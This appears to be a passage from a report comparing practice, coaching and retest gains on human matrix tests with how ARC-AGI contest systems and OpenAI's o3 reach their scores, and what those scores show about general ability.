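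Single studies can find much larger gains. In *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026) tested 203 people three times on a battery covering reasoning, speed, creativity and memory. The average score rose by about 10 IQ points with each retest, and memory improved most. The total gain was about 21 points, as much as Dutch conscripts gained in thirty years. Retesting cannot explain the Dutch rise, because the later conscripts were different men from the earlier ones, but the comparison shows that the size of a gain is poor evidence of its cause.

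A parallel form, which has new items of equal difficulty, removes only part of the gain. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) reports average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations on identical forms and 0.22 to 0.23 on parallel ones. When the new items differ only on the surface, the gain is often almost as large as on an identical form. For example, the invented matrix at the start of this report could use a star, a cross and a moon instead of the circle, square and triangle. Test-takers could not reuse the old answer, but having learned to look for a set of three shapes in every row would still give them an advantage.

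Gains from retaking a test are larger after a short interval, but they remain noticeable after several years. Raven's matrices are among the tests most sensitive to retesting, according to Armstrong and Woodley.

### Teaching the rules

Test preparation can mean familiarisation, in which people learn how the test works and what the answer sheet looks like. It can also mean practice-based training, in which people work through sample items on their own, or coaching, which adds an instructor who gives feedback and teaches strategies. The table shows Sommer and Arendasy's summary of the effects of each, next to the effects of retesting.

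| Treatment | Gain (standard deviations) | Gain (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|
| Retest on a parallel form | 0.22–0.23 | about 3 |
| Retest on an identical form | 0.37–0.42 | about 6 |
| Familiarisation | negligible | negligible |
| Practice on sample items | 0.22–0.40 | 3–6 |
| Coaching | 0.33–0.64 | 5–10 |

Coaching combines practice with instruction, and the instruction raises scores only a little more than practice alone. People apparently learn much of what a coach would teach them just by doing the test items.

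General coaching combines so many elements that it is hard to tell what each contributes. Loesche, Wiley and Hasselhorn (2015) isolated the effect of knowing the rules in *How knowing the rules affects solving the Raven Advanced Progressive Matrices Test*. Solving a hard Raven's item requires finding its rules and keeping track of several rules while working out the answer. They told some participants the rules in advance, which should have left them only the second task, and compared them with participants who had to find the rules themselves.

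People who had been taught the rules solved more items. *Working memory capacity*, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, correlates with scores on Raven's test. If this were because working memory helps people discover the rules, the correlation should have been weaker among those who had been taught them. It remained strong in three experiments, and in two of them it was stronger than in the untaught group. In a fourth experiment, eye movements suggested that taught participants more often worked out the answer from the matrix before looking at the options.

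The lesson raised scores and also changed what the test measured. Among the taught participants, differences in score depended less on who could find a rule and more on who could handle several at once. That does not mean the lesson improved anyone's working memory. A psychologist interested in working memory might prefer the test in this form, but it would be less suitable for studying how people cope with unfamiliar problems. A taught and an untaught person with the same score also have different strengths, much like the students and older people whose wrong answers Fox and Mitchum compared. AI developers who train systems on synthetic puzzles, which are machine-generated items in the style of a benchmark, give them both practice and something close to rule teaching.

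### What improves with practice

Te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007), in *Score gains on g-loaded tests: No g*, applied the method of correlated vectors to 64 retest studies with 26,990 people. After correcting for statistical artefacts, they found a correlation of −1.00 between g loadings and score gains, and concluded that the gains contained no g. The method cannot establish this for retest gains, just as it could not for the gains between generations.

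Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007), in *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*, used a statistical model to analyse the scores of 941 candidates who took an ability test with real consequences for them. The first scores showed no sign of bias. The retest scores were higher, but they reflected general ability (g) less and memory more, and they no longer predicted the outcome that the first scores had predicted.

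Other research has not found such damage. Sommer and Arendasy cite several studies in which neither retesting nor preparation changed how individual items worked or how the tests related to g. They still conclude that the gains are limited to narrow, test-specific abilities. A narrow gain can leave the measurement intact if the skill helps about equally on every matrix, because all the items then become easier together, as they would if ability had risen. Comparing items within the test will not distinguish a narrow gain from a rise in ability, but a second test of the same ability might.

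The disagreement about validity is unresolved. One possible reason is that memory plays a larger part when test items are reused or leaked. Sommer and Arendasy report that reusing disclosed items can make a test correlate more strongly with long-term memory.

Their preferred explanation of retest gains is *strategy refinement*. People approach items in different ways, some of which work better than others. On items they find fairly easy, they have enough attention left to notice which approach worked, and they remember it for next time. Very hard items take all their attention. This explanation predicts that able people should gain more from an ordinary test, because they find more of its items easy. It also predicts that an adaptive test, which gives everyone items they have about an even chance of solving, should reduce later gains.

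Studies have supported both predictions, with some exceptions. Pallentin and colleagues found no significant differences between people in how fast their overall scores improved, and so no link between improvement and initial ability. Adaptive testing also did not prevent gains when people took an ordinary test first. They may have refined their strategies by practising between sessions.

Researchers can study strategy more directly by tracking eye movements. Psychologists distinguish two broad ways of solving multiple-choice matrices. In constructive matching, people work through the matrix, picture the missing figure and then look for it among the options. In response elimination, they go back and forth between the options and the matrix, ruling out figures that do not fit. Hayes, Petrov and Sederberg (2015), in *Do We Really Become Smarter When Our Fluid-Intelligence Test Scores Improve?*,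 recorded where 35 people looked while they solved items from Raven's advanced test in two sessions.

Changes in people's eye movement patterns accounted for one third of the variation in their gains between the sessions. Once Hayes and colleagues removed this part statistically, the remaining gains were no longer significant.

Strategy accounts for one third of the differences between people's gains, not one third of the average gain. The other two thirds can't all be attributed to intelligence, because they include luck, which has a large effect when one short test score is subtracted from another. With only 35 participants, the study can't rule out a small improvement in ability. It does show that a change in strategy can look like a rise in fluid intelligence, even on the test psychologists most often use to detect one.

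### The dispute over working-memory training

Training on a task that looks nothing like the test is a stricter check for transfer than retesting or coaching. Working memory is an obvious thing to train because differences in working memory capacity and in fluid intelligence overlap by about half, so improving one might improve the other. But training might improve only the half of working memory that is unrelated to reasoning.

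Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008) reported in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* that practising a task called the *dual n-back* improved fluid intelligence. Every three seconds, a square appears somewhere on a screen and a voice speaks a letter. At n = 2, the player must respond whenever the position or the letter matches the one two steps earlier. As players improve, n goes up. Groups trained for 8, 12, 17 or 19 sessions of about half an hour and gained more on matrix tests than people who had not trained. Groups that completed more sessions appeared to gain more.

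Commercial brain-training programs adopted the task. Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013) re-examined the original results in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*. The main result combined four small studies, some with only seven or eight people in a group. Not all the groups took the same matrix test or had the same time limit. Transfer appeared in only two of the four studies. The comparison groups had mostly done nothing between the tests, so the trained groups might have tried harder the second time because they had put in weeks of effort or expected to do better.

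A larger study by Jaeggi's group in 2010 gave both matrix tests to everyone. On Raven's advanced test, the dual n-back group gained 0.98 standard deviations and the untrained group 0.10. On the other matrix test, the gains were 0.49 and 0.29, and the difference was not significant. An increase in fluid intelligence should have raised scores on both tests, so the study is weaker evidence of such an increase than the Raven's result alone suggests.

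Redick and colleagues then ran their own experiment, with 20 sessions of training and three groups:

- 24 people practised the dual n-back.
- 29 people practised a visual search task, finding a letter F among similar letters. It also became harder as they improved, but earlier research had found that success at it did not depend on working memory.
- 20 people did no training.

Every participant took 17 tests before, halfway through and after training. Eight of the tests measured fluid intelligence, using words, letters and numbers as well as shapes. Each session used a different version of the items. The researchers did not tell participants to expect improvement.

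Both training groups got better at their own task, but neither gained significantly more than the untrained group on any of the 17 tests. There was also no sign that more sessions had a greater effect. Many participants in the dual n-back group still thought the training had worked. Ten of 23 said the study had changed how they went about their daily activities, compared with five of 49 in the other two groups. One said the training had improved their ability to multitask, but the three multitasking tests showed no benefit.

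The study had good power to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one, because with groups of this size the margin of error on a single test is roughly half a standard deviation in either direction. Scores on three of the fluid tests were also close to the maximum from the start. But other studies found similar results. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* describes another attempt at replication, also with 20 sessions. In *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues trained people to remember items while doing a second task. Their participants improved on similar memory tasks with new materials, but not on fluid intelligence.

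In meta-analyses, the apparent benefit of working memory training for reasoning depended on the comparison group. In 2013, Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme found that training improved verbal working memory by 0.79 standard deviations, spatial working memory by 0.52 and nonverbal reasoning by 0.19. The reasoning benefit was 0.38 in the 12 comparisons with untrained controls and zero in the 10 comparisons with controls who had done some other activity. In 2016, they and Redick extended the analysis to 145 comparisons and again found no convincing benefit for reasoning when the controls had also received some treatment. Studies with larger gains in working memory did not find larger gains in reasoning, although they should have if the first caused the second.

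Jaeggi's group defended the training in a 2011 study of children, arguing that transfer depended on how much a child had improved at the training task, so an average over all the children could hide it. That may be true, but children who improve a lot may also differ from the rest in motivation or ability. Once researchers sort participants by their progress, comparison with a control group no longer rules out those differences as the explanation.

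A 2015 meta-analysis by Jacky Au, Jaeggi and others covered 20 studies of n-back training in healthy adults and found a benefit of 0.24 standard deviations on fluid intelligence. Melby-Lervåg and Hulme replied that the benefit fell to 0.13 when they allowed for differences between groups before training, and that it was no longer significant in studies with active controls. Au and colleagues disputed how Melby-Lervåg and Hulme had coded the studies, and argued that the type of control group did not itself explain the results.

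One of their arguments is somewhat persuasive. If expectations and effort raised scores, people in active control groups should improve more than people who did nothing, but Au and colleagues found no such difference. Redick's team found none either, but they had tried not to raise anyone's expectations, so their experiment was not a strong test of the placebo explanation.

Researchers now disagree over whether training's effect on reasoning is small or zero. Even defenders of the training estimate a gain of only 0.24 standard deviations, measured largely with matrix tests, which is about as much as people gain from taking a parallel form once. Weeks of demanding training greatly improved performance on the trained task and clearly improved it on similar tasks, but improved reasoning slightly at most. These results provide little evidence about whether years of schooling could do more.

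### When a practised score is more accurate

A retest score can be more accurate than the first even if ability hasn't risen. Lievens and colleagues distinguished three causes of retest gains that affect validity differently. If ability has risen, the new score is as accurate as the old one. If people have learned tricks for the test, the new score is less accurate. If anxiety, confusion about the instructions or an unfamiliar format held them back the first time, the new score is more accurate.

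Suppose two people of equal ability take a matrix test. One did such puzzles at school and gets 24 items right. The other has never seen one, loses time working out what to do, and gets 18. On a parallel form they get 26 and 25. Their average has risen by 4.5 points although neither reasons any better, but the second pair of scores reflects their equal ability much more closely.

Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling (2019), in *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, found evidence that falling anxiety contributes to retest gains in people who took a matrix test seven times. Their model separated two reasons why anxious people might score lower: anxiety might interfere with their reasoning, or people who reason less well might have more cause to worry. Interference lowered scores in the first two sessions but was much weaker in the second, and scores rose most between those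 two sessions. They kept rising until the fourth session, after the interference had disappeared, so falling anxiety cannot have been the only cause of the gains.

An unfamiliar format probably matters more for some tests and test takers than for others. Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018) suggest in *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* that people need time to get used to unusual tasks, such as comparing each item with the one three steps earlier. But familiarisation has a negligible effect on scores, which suggests that most people who grew up with tests lose little by not knowing the format.

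Practice also makes scores harder to compare. *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* (2005) followed candidates who had taken several admission tests, some of them twice. On a knowledge test, the second score predicted academic performance better than the first. But among people with the same passing score, those who had reached it on their first attempt later did better in their studies than those who had needed two. A second score can therefore measure a person more fairly but still be misleading when compared with other people's first scores. Comparisons are fairest when everyone has had the same amount of practice before the test that counts.

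### The pattern of a general gain

Salthouse (2013) proposed sorting the causes of a change in test scores by how far their effects are likely to generalise. Memory for particular items is the narrowest of them. The same idea can be turned into predictions about where a gain should appear:

| What has changed | Same items | New items, same rules | Reasoning tests with other rules | Intellectual work outside tests |
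|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the answers | Gain | None | None | None |
| Knowledge of the rules | Gain | Gain | Little or none | Little or none |
| Less anxiety about tests | Gain | Gain | Gain | Little or none |
| Ability to reason | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |

Lower anxiety and better reasoning can both raise test scores, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the testing room. This is why Gulliksen's question about a coached pupil's schoolwork remains important. The comparison group should take the same tests equally often and put as much effort into some other activity. A gain that disappears within weeks probably doesn't reflect a change in ability.

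If g rises, the score on each test should rise in proportion to that test's g loading. In Redick's experiment, the two Raven's tests had g loadings of .71 and .67, while two tests of speed in comparing strings of letters and numbers had loadings of .21 and .16. A rise in g of half a standard deviation should have raised the Raven's scores by about 0.36 and 0.34 standard deviations, and the comparison scores by only 0.11 and 0.08. A rise confined to fluid intelligence might leave the speed tests unchanged, but it should still raise scores on number series and verbal analogies as well as matrices. If only the matrix scores rise, the most likely explanation is that people have become better at matrices.

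## Systems built for the ARC puzzle contests, 2024 to 2026

Some of the AI systems that do well on ARC puzzles were trained on coloured grids alone, and some are language models cut down to produce only grids. These systems show how far preparation for a single format can raise a score, because they lack the lifetime of other experience that a person still brings to a test after weeks of practising matrix items.

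Many of these systems come from the yearly contests that ARC Prize has run since 2024 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Entries run on fixed hardware without internet access, so they cannot call a commercial model, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* requires prize winners to publish their code. In the ARC-AGI-2 contests, an entry has twelve hours on four NVIDIA L4 chips to solve 240 hidden puzzles, or about 12 minutes of one chip's time per puzzle. Half of these puzzles are semi-private and determine the standings during the contest, while the other half are private and determine the winners.

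In 2024, when the contest used ARC-AGI-1, the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 percent. The leading team did not publish its code, so first prize went to a team called the ARChitects, which scored 53.5 percent. The 2025 contest used the harder ARC-AGI-2. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, won it with 24.03 percent at about $0.20 per puzzle (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won the 2026 contest with 91.25 percent, and four teams passed ARC Prize's target of 85 percent (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

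### How a typical entry works

ARC-AGI-2 comes with only a thousand training puzzles, very few for a neural network, so the leading teams of 2024 and 2025 made more. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes several ways of doing this. The simplest is to write a small program for each known puzzle that produces new grids with the same rule. A more ambitious way is to have a language model invent new rules and write the programs for them. NVARC did this and trained its model on 104,539 puzzles, about 90 percent of them synthetic.

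*Augmentation* multiplies the puzzles further. Turning every grid in a puzzle by 90 degrees, or swapping red and blue throughout, produces another valid puzzle whose rule has changed in the same way. There are eight ways to turn and mirror a grid, and more than three million ways to rearrange ten colours. Augmentation expanded NVARC's training set to 3.26 million samples, about 31 per puzzle.

The model began as Qwen3-4B, a small open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team cut its vocabulary to 16 symbols, which cover the ten colours, the end of a row and a few markers, so the finished model can't write words. According to NVIDIA, the team did the complex reasoning in advance, when making the synthetic puzzles, so that a small model could do the rest quickly.

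For each hidden puzzle, the version that the team later released goes through five steps:

1. *Training on the examples.* The program adds a fresh set of adjustable weights to the model and trains them on 128 altered copies of the puzzle's own examples, in eight orientations and 16 colour schemes. This is the test-time training.
2. *Altering the test input.* It prepares 16 versions of the grid that needs an answer, in eight orientations with two colour schemes each.
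3. *Searching for answers.* For each version, the model builds an output grid cell by cell and assigns a probability to every possible colour. The search follows every branch whose total probability stays above 0.2 and abandons the rest.
4. *Checking the candidates.* The program turns each surviving grid back to its original orientation and colours. It then measures how probable the model finds that grid in eight new versions of the puzzle.
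5. *Voting.* Each candidate gets one point for every time the search found it, minus a penalty for being improbable in step 4. The two best candidates become the two permitted attempts.

The search keeps a grid only if its probability is above a threshold. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the grid's cells, so the search returns an answer only if the model assigns a probability close to 1 to every cell. For a grid of 100 cells, a probability of 98 percent per cell gives 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, and the search drops the grid, while 99 percent per cell gives about 0.37, which is enough to keep it.

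The penalty in the vote is the average negative logarithm of the candidate's probability. A grid that the search found nine times, with a penalty of 0.4, scores 9 − 0.4 = 8.6 and beats one that it found four times with a penalty of 0.1, which scores 3.9. Voting helps because the search should still find a correct answer when the puzzle's orientation or colours change, while mistakes that depend on the grid's layout tend to differ between versions.

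### What each part contributes

Nguyen and Trinh entered modified versions of NVARC's released system in the 2026 contest and recorded how they did on the semi-private puzzles:

| Version | Runs | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Released system | 4 | 28.96 |
| No test-time training or search | 1 | 10.42 |
| Extra training on real puzzles | 22 | 31.72 |
| Extra training on real puzzles, with better use of the chips | 5 | 33.06 |
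| Extra training on real puzzles and 95,993 synthetic ones | 1 | 28.61 |
| Extra training mainly on 36,000 synthetic puzzles of another kind | 2 | 26.88 |

Small differences in the table mean little, since scores from repeated runs of an identical system have a standard deviation of about two points. Chance also inflates the best scores on a leaderboard. The best of the 22 runs with extra real puzzles scored 34.44 percent, almost three points above the average of the 22, though all of them used the same model or a slightly earlier version of it. Ranking the finalists on separate private puzzles removes some of this inflation.

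Test-time training and search, which the system does after it has seen a puzzle, have the largest effect. Without them, the system lost 18.5 of its 29 points. This was a single run, and it also used a different method of choosing the final answers, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a loss. The model evidently did not learn enough before the contest to answer new puzzles directly.

More synthetic puzzles did not improve the model's score on real evaluation puzzles. In the run with 36,000 synthetic puzzles, the number it solved rose from 14 to 148 out of 240 on new puzzles from the same generator, but went from 9 to 8 out of 47 on the real ones. Redick's team found the same pattern in people who practised the dual n-back.

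This failure is only limited evidence about synthetic puzzles. NVARC's model had already trained on more than 90,000 of them, so these experiments can't show how it would have done without them. The 36,000 new puzzles came from only 72 programs. Nguyen and Trinh's other collection had 12,000 different rules, but its puzzles did not look much like ARC's. In its example pairs, no output grid was larger than its input, and 10 percent of outputs had the same shape as the input, compared with 70 percent in the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

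Extra training on real puzzles raised the average by 2.8 points. The real set contained only 1,147 different puzzles, compared with tens of thousands of synthetic ones, so resemblance to the test seems to have mattered more than quantity. The model may have learned the kinds of rule that ARC's designers tend to invent, which would count as knowledge of the rules in Salthouse's scheme for human gains.

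Chollet and colleagues describe the puzzles as impossible to prepare for individually, because each follows a different logic. The contest entries don't prepare for specific hidden puzzles, but they still train on a large scale. A system doesn't need to have trained on a hidden puzzle's rule if it has trained on the parts of that rule and can fit a new combination of them to the examples.

### Networks trained only on puzzles

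NVARC's developers converted a model that had already been trained on ordinary text, but several other models started with random weights. The best known is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the company Sapient Intelligence released in 2025. It has 27 million parameters, or adjustable weights, while large language models have thousands of times as many. HRM has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, a design inspired by the brain, and its developers attributed much of its performance to this hierarchy.

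ARC Prize tested that explanation in "The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI" (2025) by changing or removing parts of the system. An ordinary transformer, the network design behind language models, did almost as well as the hierarchy it replaced. Most of the benefit came from the procedure around the network, especially training it to revise its own answer repeatedly. Augmentation also mattered. Training on other puzzles helped little compared with training on the examples from the puzzles HRM had to solve.

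The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, supports this diagnosis. It drops the hierarchy but keeps the repeated revision of its answer. A single network with 7 million parameters stores a current answer and numerical working notes. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the notes several times and then uses them to improve the answer. TRM scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and its paper won the top paper prize in the 2025 contest.

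Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that reached nearly the same scores after an hour and a half of training on one gaming graphics card. It trains on the training puzzles and the examples from the evaluation puzzles, whose answers remain hidden. The network also learns a separate set of numbers for each puzzle, which it uses to select the rule to apply. It needs more training to solve a new puzzle. Vakde argues that the training puzzles contain every concept the evaluation puzzles require, as ARC's designers intended. The network has to learn a new combination of those concepts from a few examples.

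CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has no prior training. It starts from random weights for every puzzle and spends about 20 minutes looking for the shortest description of that puzzle's grids, on the principle that the simplest account of the examples will also predict the missing answer. With only 76,000 parameters, it solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, a score that practice on other puzzles cannot explain.

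| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20 | 4 |
| TRM | 7 million | 45 | 8 |
| Vakde's transformer | small | 44 | 7 |
| Unnamed 2026 entry | 76 million | – | 35.69 |

The last row shows a network trained from scratch for the 2026 contest. Faisal reports its score from the public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private puzzles. The other systems' scores are weaker evidence because they come from published evaluation puzzles, and developers can adjust their methods to those. Even so, a network with 76 million parameters scored well above NVARC, which had won a year earlier with 24 percent, using a model about 50 times larger.

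The average person tested solved 76 percent of ARC-AGI-1 and 60 percent of ARC-AGI-2, according to Vahdati and colleagues. Networks that can only solve grid puzzles have therefore scored more than half the human average on both tests. Such scores do not require language, knowledge of the world or any skill beyond grids.

Similar scores can come from very different systems. *BDH-CQ* (2026) presents a 150-million-parameter model, trained on ARC-style puzzles, that solved 29.5 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. The paper compares it with GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose OpenAI model that scored 34.2 percent on ARC Prize's leaderboard at a low effort setting. Luna can also write programs and summarise contracts, abilities that these scores do not measure.

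The narrow systems show that the score alone is insufficient evidence of general ability, though a general-purpose model with a similar score may still have it. This evidence does not extend to scores of 90 percent, which no small network trained from scratch is known to have reached. The hardest puzzles may require something that such networks lack, but the rise from 8 to almost 36 percent in about a year makes it risky to predict a limit.

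*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the ARChitects' winning system from 2024 solved 56.0 percent of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 2.5 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test. People's average fell by only 16 points. o3, a general-purpose model, fell from 53.0 to 3.0 percent on the same two sets, so the drop was not limited to systems built for the contest. These results show that success on the first version predicted very little about success on harder puzzles in the same format.

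### Coding agents built on open language models

In 2026, some of the leading entries relied instead on open language models that can write programs, follow instructions and reason at length about many subjects. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such entry, which scored 87.22 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

The system is built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has more than 100 billion parameters. For each puzzle, several copies of the model work independently as *coding agents*, which can write programs, run them and read the results. Each agent writes a program to turn the input grids into the output grids and tests it on the examples. Another agent, the refiner, inspects the solutions and revises the candidate answers. This is a refinement loop, which proposes an answer, then repeatedly checks and revises it. The agents run on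 Codex, software that OpenAI developed for ordinary programming work.

Much of Frieder's effort went into fitting such a large model onto four small chips. Flash-Next consists of many specialised parts, called experts, and uses only a few at a time. Frieder removed some of them and stored the rest at low precision, about three bits per number. Another round of training recovered some of the lost accuracy. A small helper model, trained on records of the agents' work, predicts the next words so that the large one can write faster. Frieder also used the records for reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely, and loaded the resulting weights in one of the selected submissions.

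Nguyen and Trinh used the same base model in the same contest and reached 56.67 percent on the semi-private puzzles. They too removed experts from the model and gave it a tool for checking its programs. Because the base model, chips and time limit were the same, the 30-point gap between the two entries must come from differences in how the teams trained the model, fitted it onto the chips and organised its work.

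Some of the 30 points may reflect engineering that recovered ability the model already had but could not use on such limited hardware, rather than adaptation to ARC. A score for Flash-Next running without contest limits would help to separate recovered ability from new skill, but *Results*, ARC Prize's list of verified scores, does not include one.

ARC Prize measured a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, at 42.4 percent on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, with no twelve-hour limit and no special preparation. Nguyen and Trinh's first attempts to run it at full effort within the contest limits scored only 26.81 percent. After much work on the system around it, they reached 44.03 percent. This gain of 17 points brought the model only to about the level it had reached by itself without the time limit.

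Nguyen and Trinh found that the model lost points when it reached its limit on reasoning length. In one set of 344 attempts on the public evaluation puzzles, it hit the limit 168 times and had to answer at once. Only 8 percent of those answers were right. When it finished reasoning before the limit, it was right 42 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the length of its reasoning, although long attempts also tend to be on harder puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh therefore rearranged the schedule so that every puzzle got one long attempt before any got a second. They also had the model write a program after each answer and checked the program against the examples.

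Training on ARC puzzles contributed much less. After the researchers trained the model on 1,036 of its own successful chains of reasoning, the number of public evaluation items it solved in single attempts rose only from 57 to 63 out of 172, even though the training had included solutions to some of the same puzzles. When they had earlier used 37,201 examples to train it to answer directly, without reasoning first, it scored 2.08 percent. This model evidently solves ARC puzzles by reasoning at length, and the researchers could not replace that reasoning with training on direct answers.

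Nearly all of Qwen3.8-27B's score, then, seems to come from the base model. Some of that score may reflect practice, because ARC's public puzzles and solutions have been online for years and Alibaba could have trained the model on them. Contest entrants cannot measure how much this helped. But the model's unassisted 42.4 percent is far above the 2025 champion's 24.03 percent, so better base models probably account for a large part of the jump between the two contests.

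The performance of Frieder's entry is harder to attribute to particular components. Frieder concludes that it came from many complementary choices rather than any single component. When components depend on one another, there may be no unique way to divide the credit. Suppose a model solves 40 percent of puzzles by itself and 80 percent when it can test its programs. The testing software adds 40 points, but all 80 depend on the model, because the software cannot solve any puzzles alone.

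The two kinds of entry depend on special preparation to different degrees. Without its synthetic puzzles, reduced vocabulary and test-time training, NVARC is a small language model that nobody would expect to win the contest. An unprepared Qwen3.8-27B matches the prepared version if it has enough time.

### Adaptation by the system and by its designers

Test-time training and refinement loops look like the efficient learning that Chollet equates with intelligence. In its analysis of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that "refinement is intelligence" and described adaptation as the core mode of intelligence.

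NVARC's results give this view some support. The system cannot have memorised the hidden puzzles, and it loses most of its score when it cannot adapt to them. CompressARC is a clearer case, since everything it learns about a puzzle comes from that puzzle's examples. People solving a matrix item also work out the rule after seeing it, and psychologists regard this as what the test should measure.

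Sceptics can reply that people designed the adaptation. Developers who train a system on rotated and recoloured copies of a puzzle have to know that these changes usually leave the rule intact. That is true of most ARC puzzles but not of problems in general. A map can still be read sideways, but swapping its colours for land and water makes it wrong. NVARC's developers supplied that knowledge and chose the number of copies, the search threshold and the voting rule. CompressARC had no pretraining, but its developers also built symmetries of the grids into its network.

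The designers' contribution is unusually easy to see in AlexNot, a 2026 system with no neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes how AlexNot searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by pattern detectors based on the basic knowledge that ARC assumes. It solved 13.33 percent of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which would have earned third place in 2025 if it had done as well on the private set. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and cost $0.000035. The program adapts to each puzzle by finding a new combination of operations, but its designers chose which patterns it could detect.

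NVARC's system also differs from human learners in that it resets its adjustable weights after each of the 240 puzzles, so nothing it learns from one puzzle carries over to the next. People who retake a matrix test keep what they have learned about how such items work. In NVARC's case, the developers did that kind of learning between submissions.

Chollet's own definition of general intelligence supports the sceptics on this point. He and his colleagues describe it as the ability to solve new problems for which a system was "neither explicitly designed nor trained". NVARC's developers designed and trained it for ARC. It can adapt to a new rule, but only within one format, and its score is not evidence that it could adapt to a new kind of problem. In the equation from the start of this report, most of its score belongs under test-specific skill, even though that skill is more flexible than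 recalling memorised answers.

The coding agents are better evidence of general ability. They write a program, test it on examples and revise it, a method that programmers use on all sorts of problems and that requires no assumptions about colours or rotations. But the method requires examples to check against, which ARC always provides and many unfamiliar problems do not. Reinforcement learning on the agents' own puzzle runs could also make them better at ARC without helping them elsewhere.

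Some developers have taken their methods beyond static grids, but they adapted their systems to the new kind of problem. Frieder's agents also scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3's games, using a separate pipeline that Frieder built for the games. Case and Danger built a separate version of AlexNot that finds differential equations in noisy data. A stricter test of general ability would give an unchanged system a kind of puzzle that its developers had never heard of.

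## OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1 and the cost of its answers

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored far above every entry in that year's ARC contest. This general-purpose language model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. GPT-3 had solved none of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5 percent in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that the o3 preview solved 75.7 percent of the semi-private puzzles at one setting and 87.5 percent at another.

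At the cheaper setting, the model made six attempts at each puzzle before submitting an answer, and at the expensive one it made 1,024. ARC Prize's token counts imply that each attempt averaged about 56,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at both settings, the length of a short novel. The expensive setting used about 172 times as much computation, and the extra therefore went into more attempts rather than longer ones.

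The dollar costs are estimates, because OpenAI never sold the preview. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, give the first estimates as $20 per puzzle for the cheaper setting and $3,460 for the expensive one. In March 2025, ARC Prize recalculated them using the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) noticed that the estimate for the cheaper setting had risen tenfold, and presumed that the expensive one had risen to about $30,000. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, and the estimates fell.

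| | 6 attempts per puzzle | 1,024 attempts per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private puzzles solved | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation puzzles solved | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens per semi-private puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Minutes per semi-private puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Cost per puzzle, first estimate | $20 | $3,460 |
| Cost per puzzle, March 2025 estimate | about $200 | about $30,000 |
| Cost per puzzle, December 2025 estimate | $26 | $4,560 |

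OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 75 percent of the public training puzzles, or about 300 of the 400. ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how many points the training added. The semi-private puzzles were not among the 300, but the training may still have helped o3 solve them, since people who practise matrix items also do better on new ones.

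### How people do on the same puzzles

LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, gave the 800 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 to 1,729 online workers, most of whom got five puzzles. The workers had up to three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether it was right.

| Attempts allowed | Training puzzles solved | Evaluation puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% |
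| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% |

The human average of 76 percent in the previous section matches the figure for three attempts at the easier training puzzles. ARC Prize accepts two answers per puzzle, so the fairest comparison is between 60.2 percent for people and 82.8 percent for o3, both on the public evaluation puzzles. About a quarter of the people assigned to those puzzles dropped out. Depending on how they would have done on the puzzles they skipped, the human average could be between 52.4 and 65.4 percent, still well below o3's score.

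That does not make o3 better than people at their best. LeGris and colleagues paid participants $10 for about half an hour's work, and they warn that their averages reflect how online workers perform at that rate of pay. About ten people tried each puzzle, and 98.8 percent of the puzzles were solved by at least one person.

### The version OpenAI released

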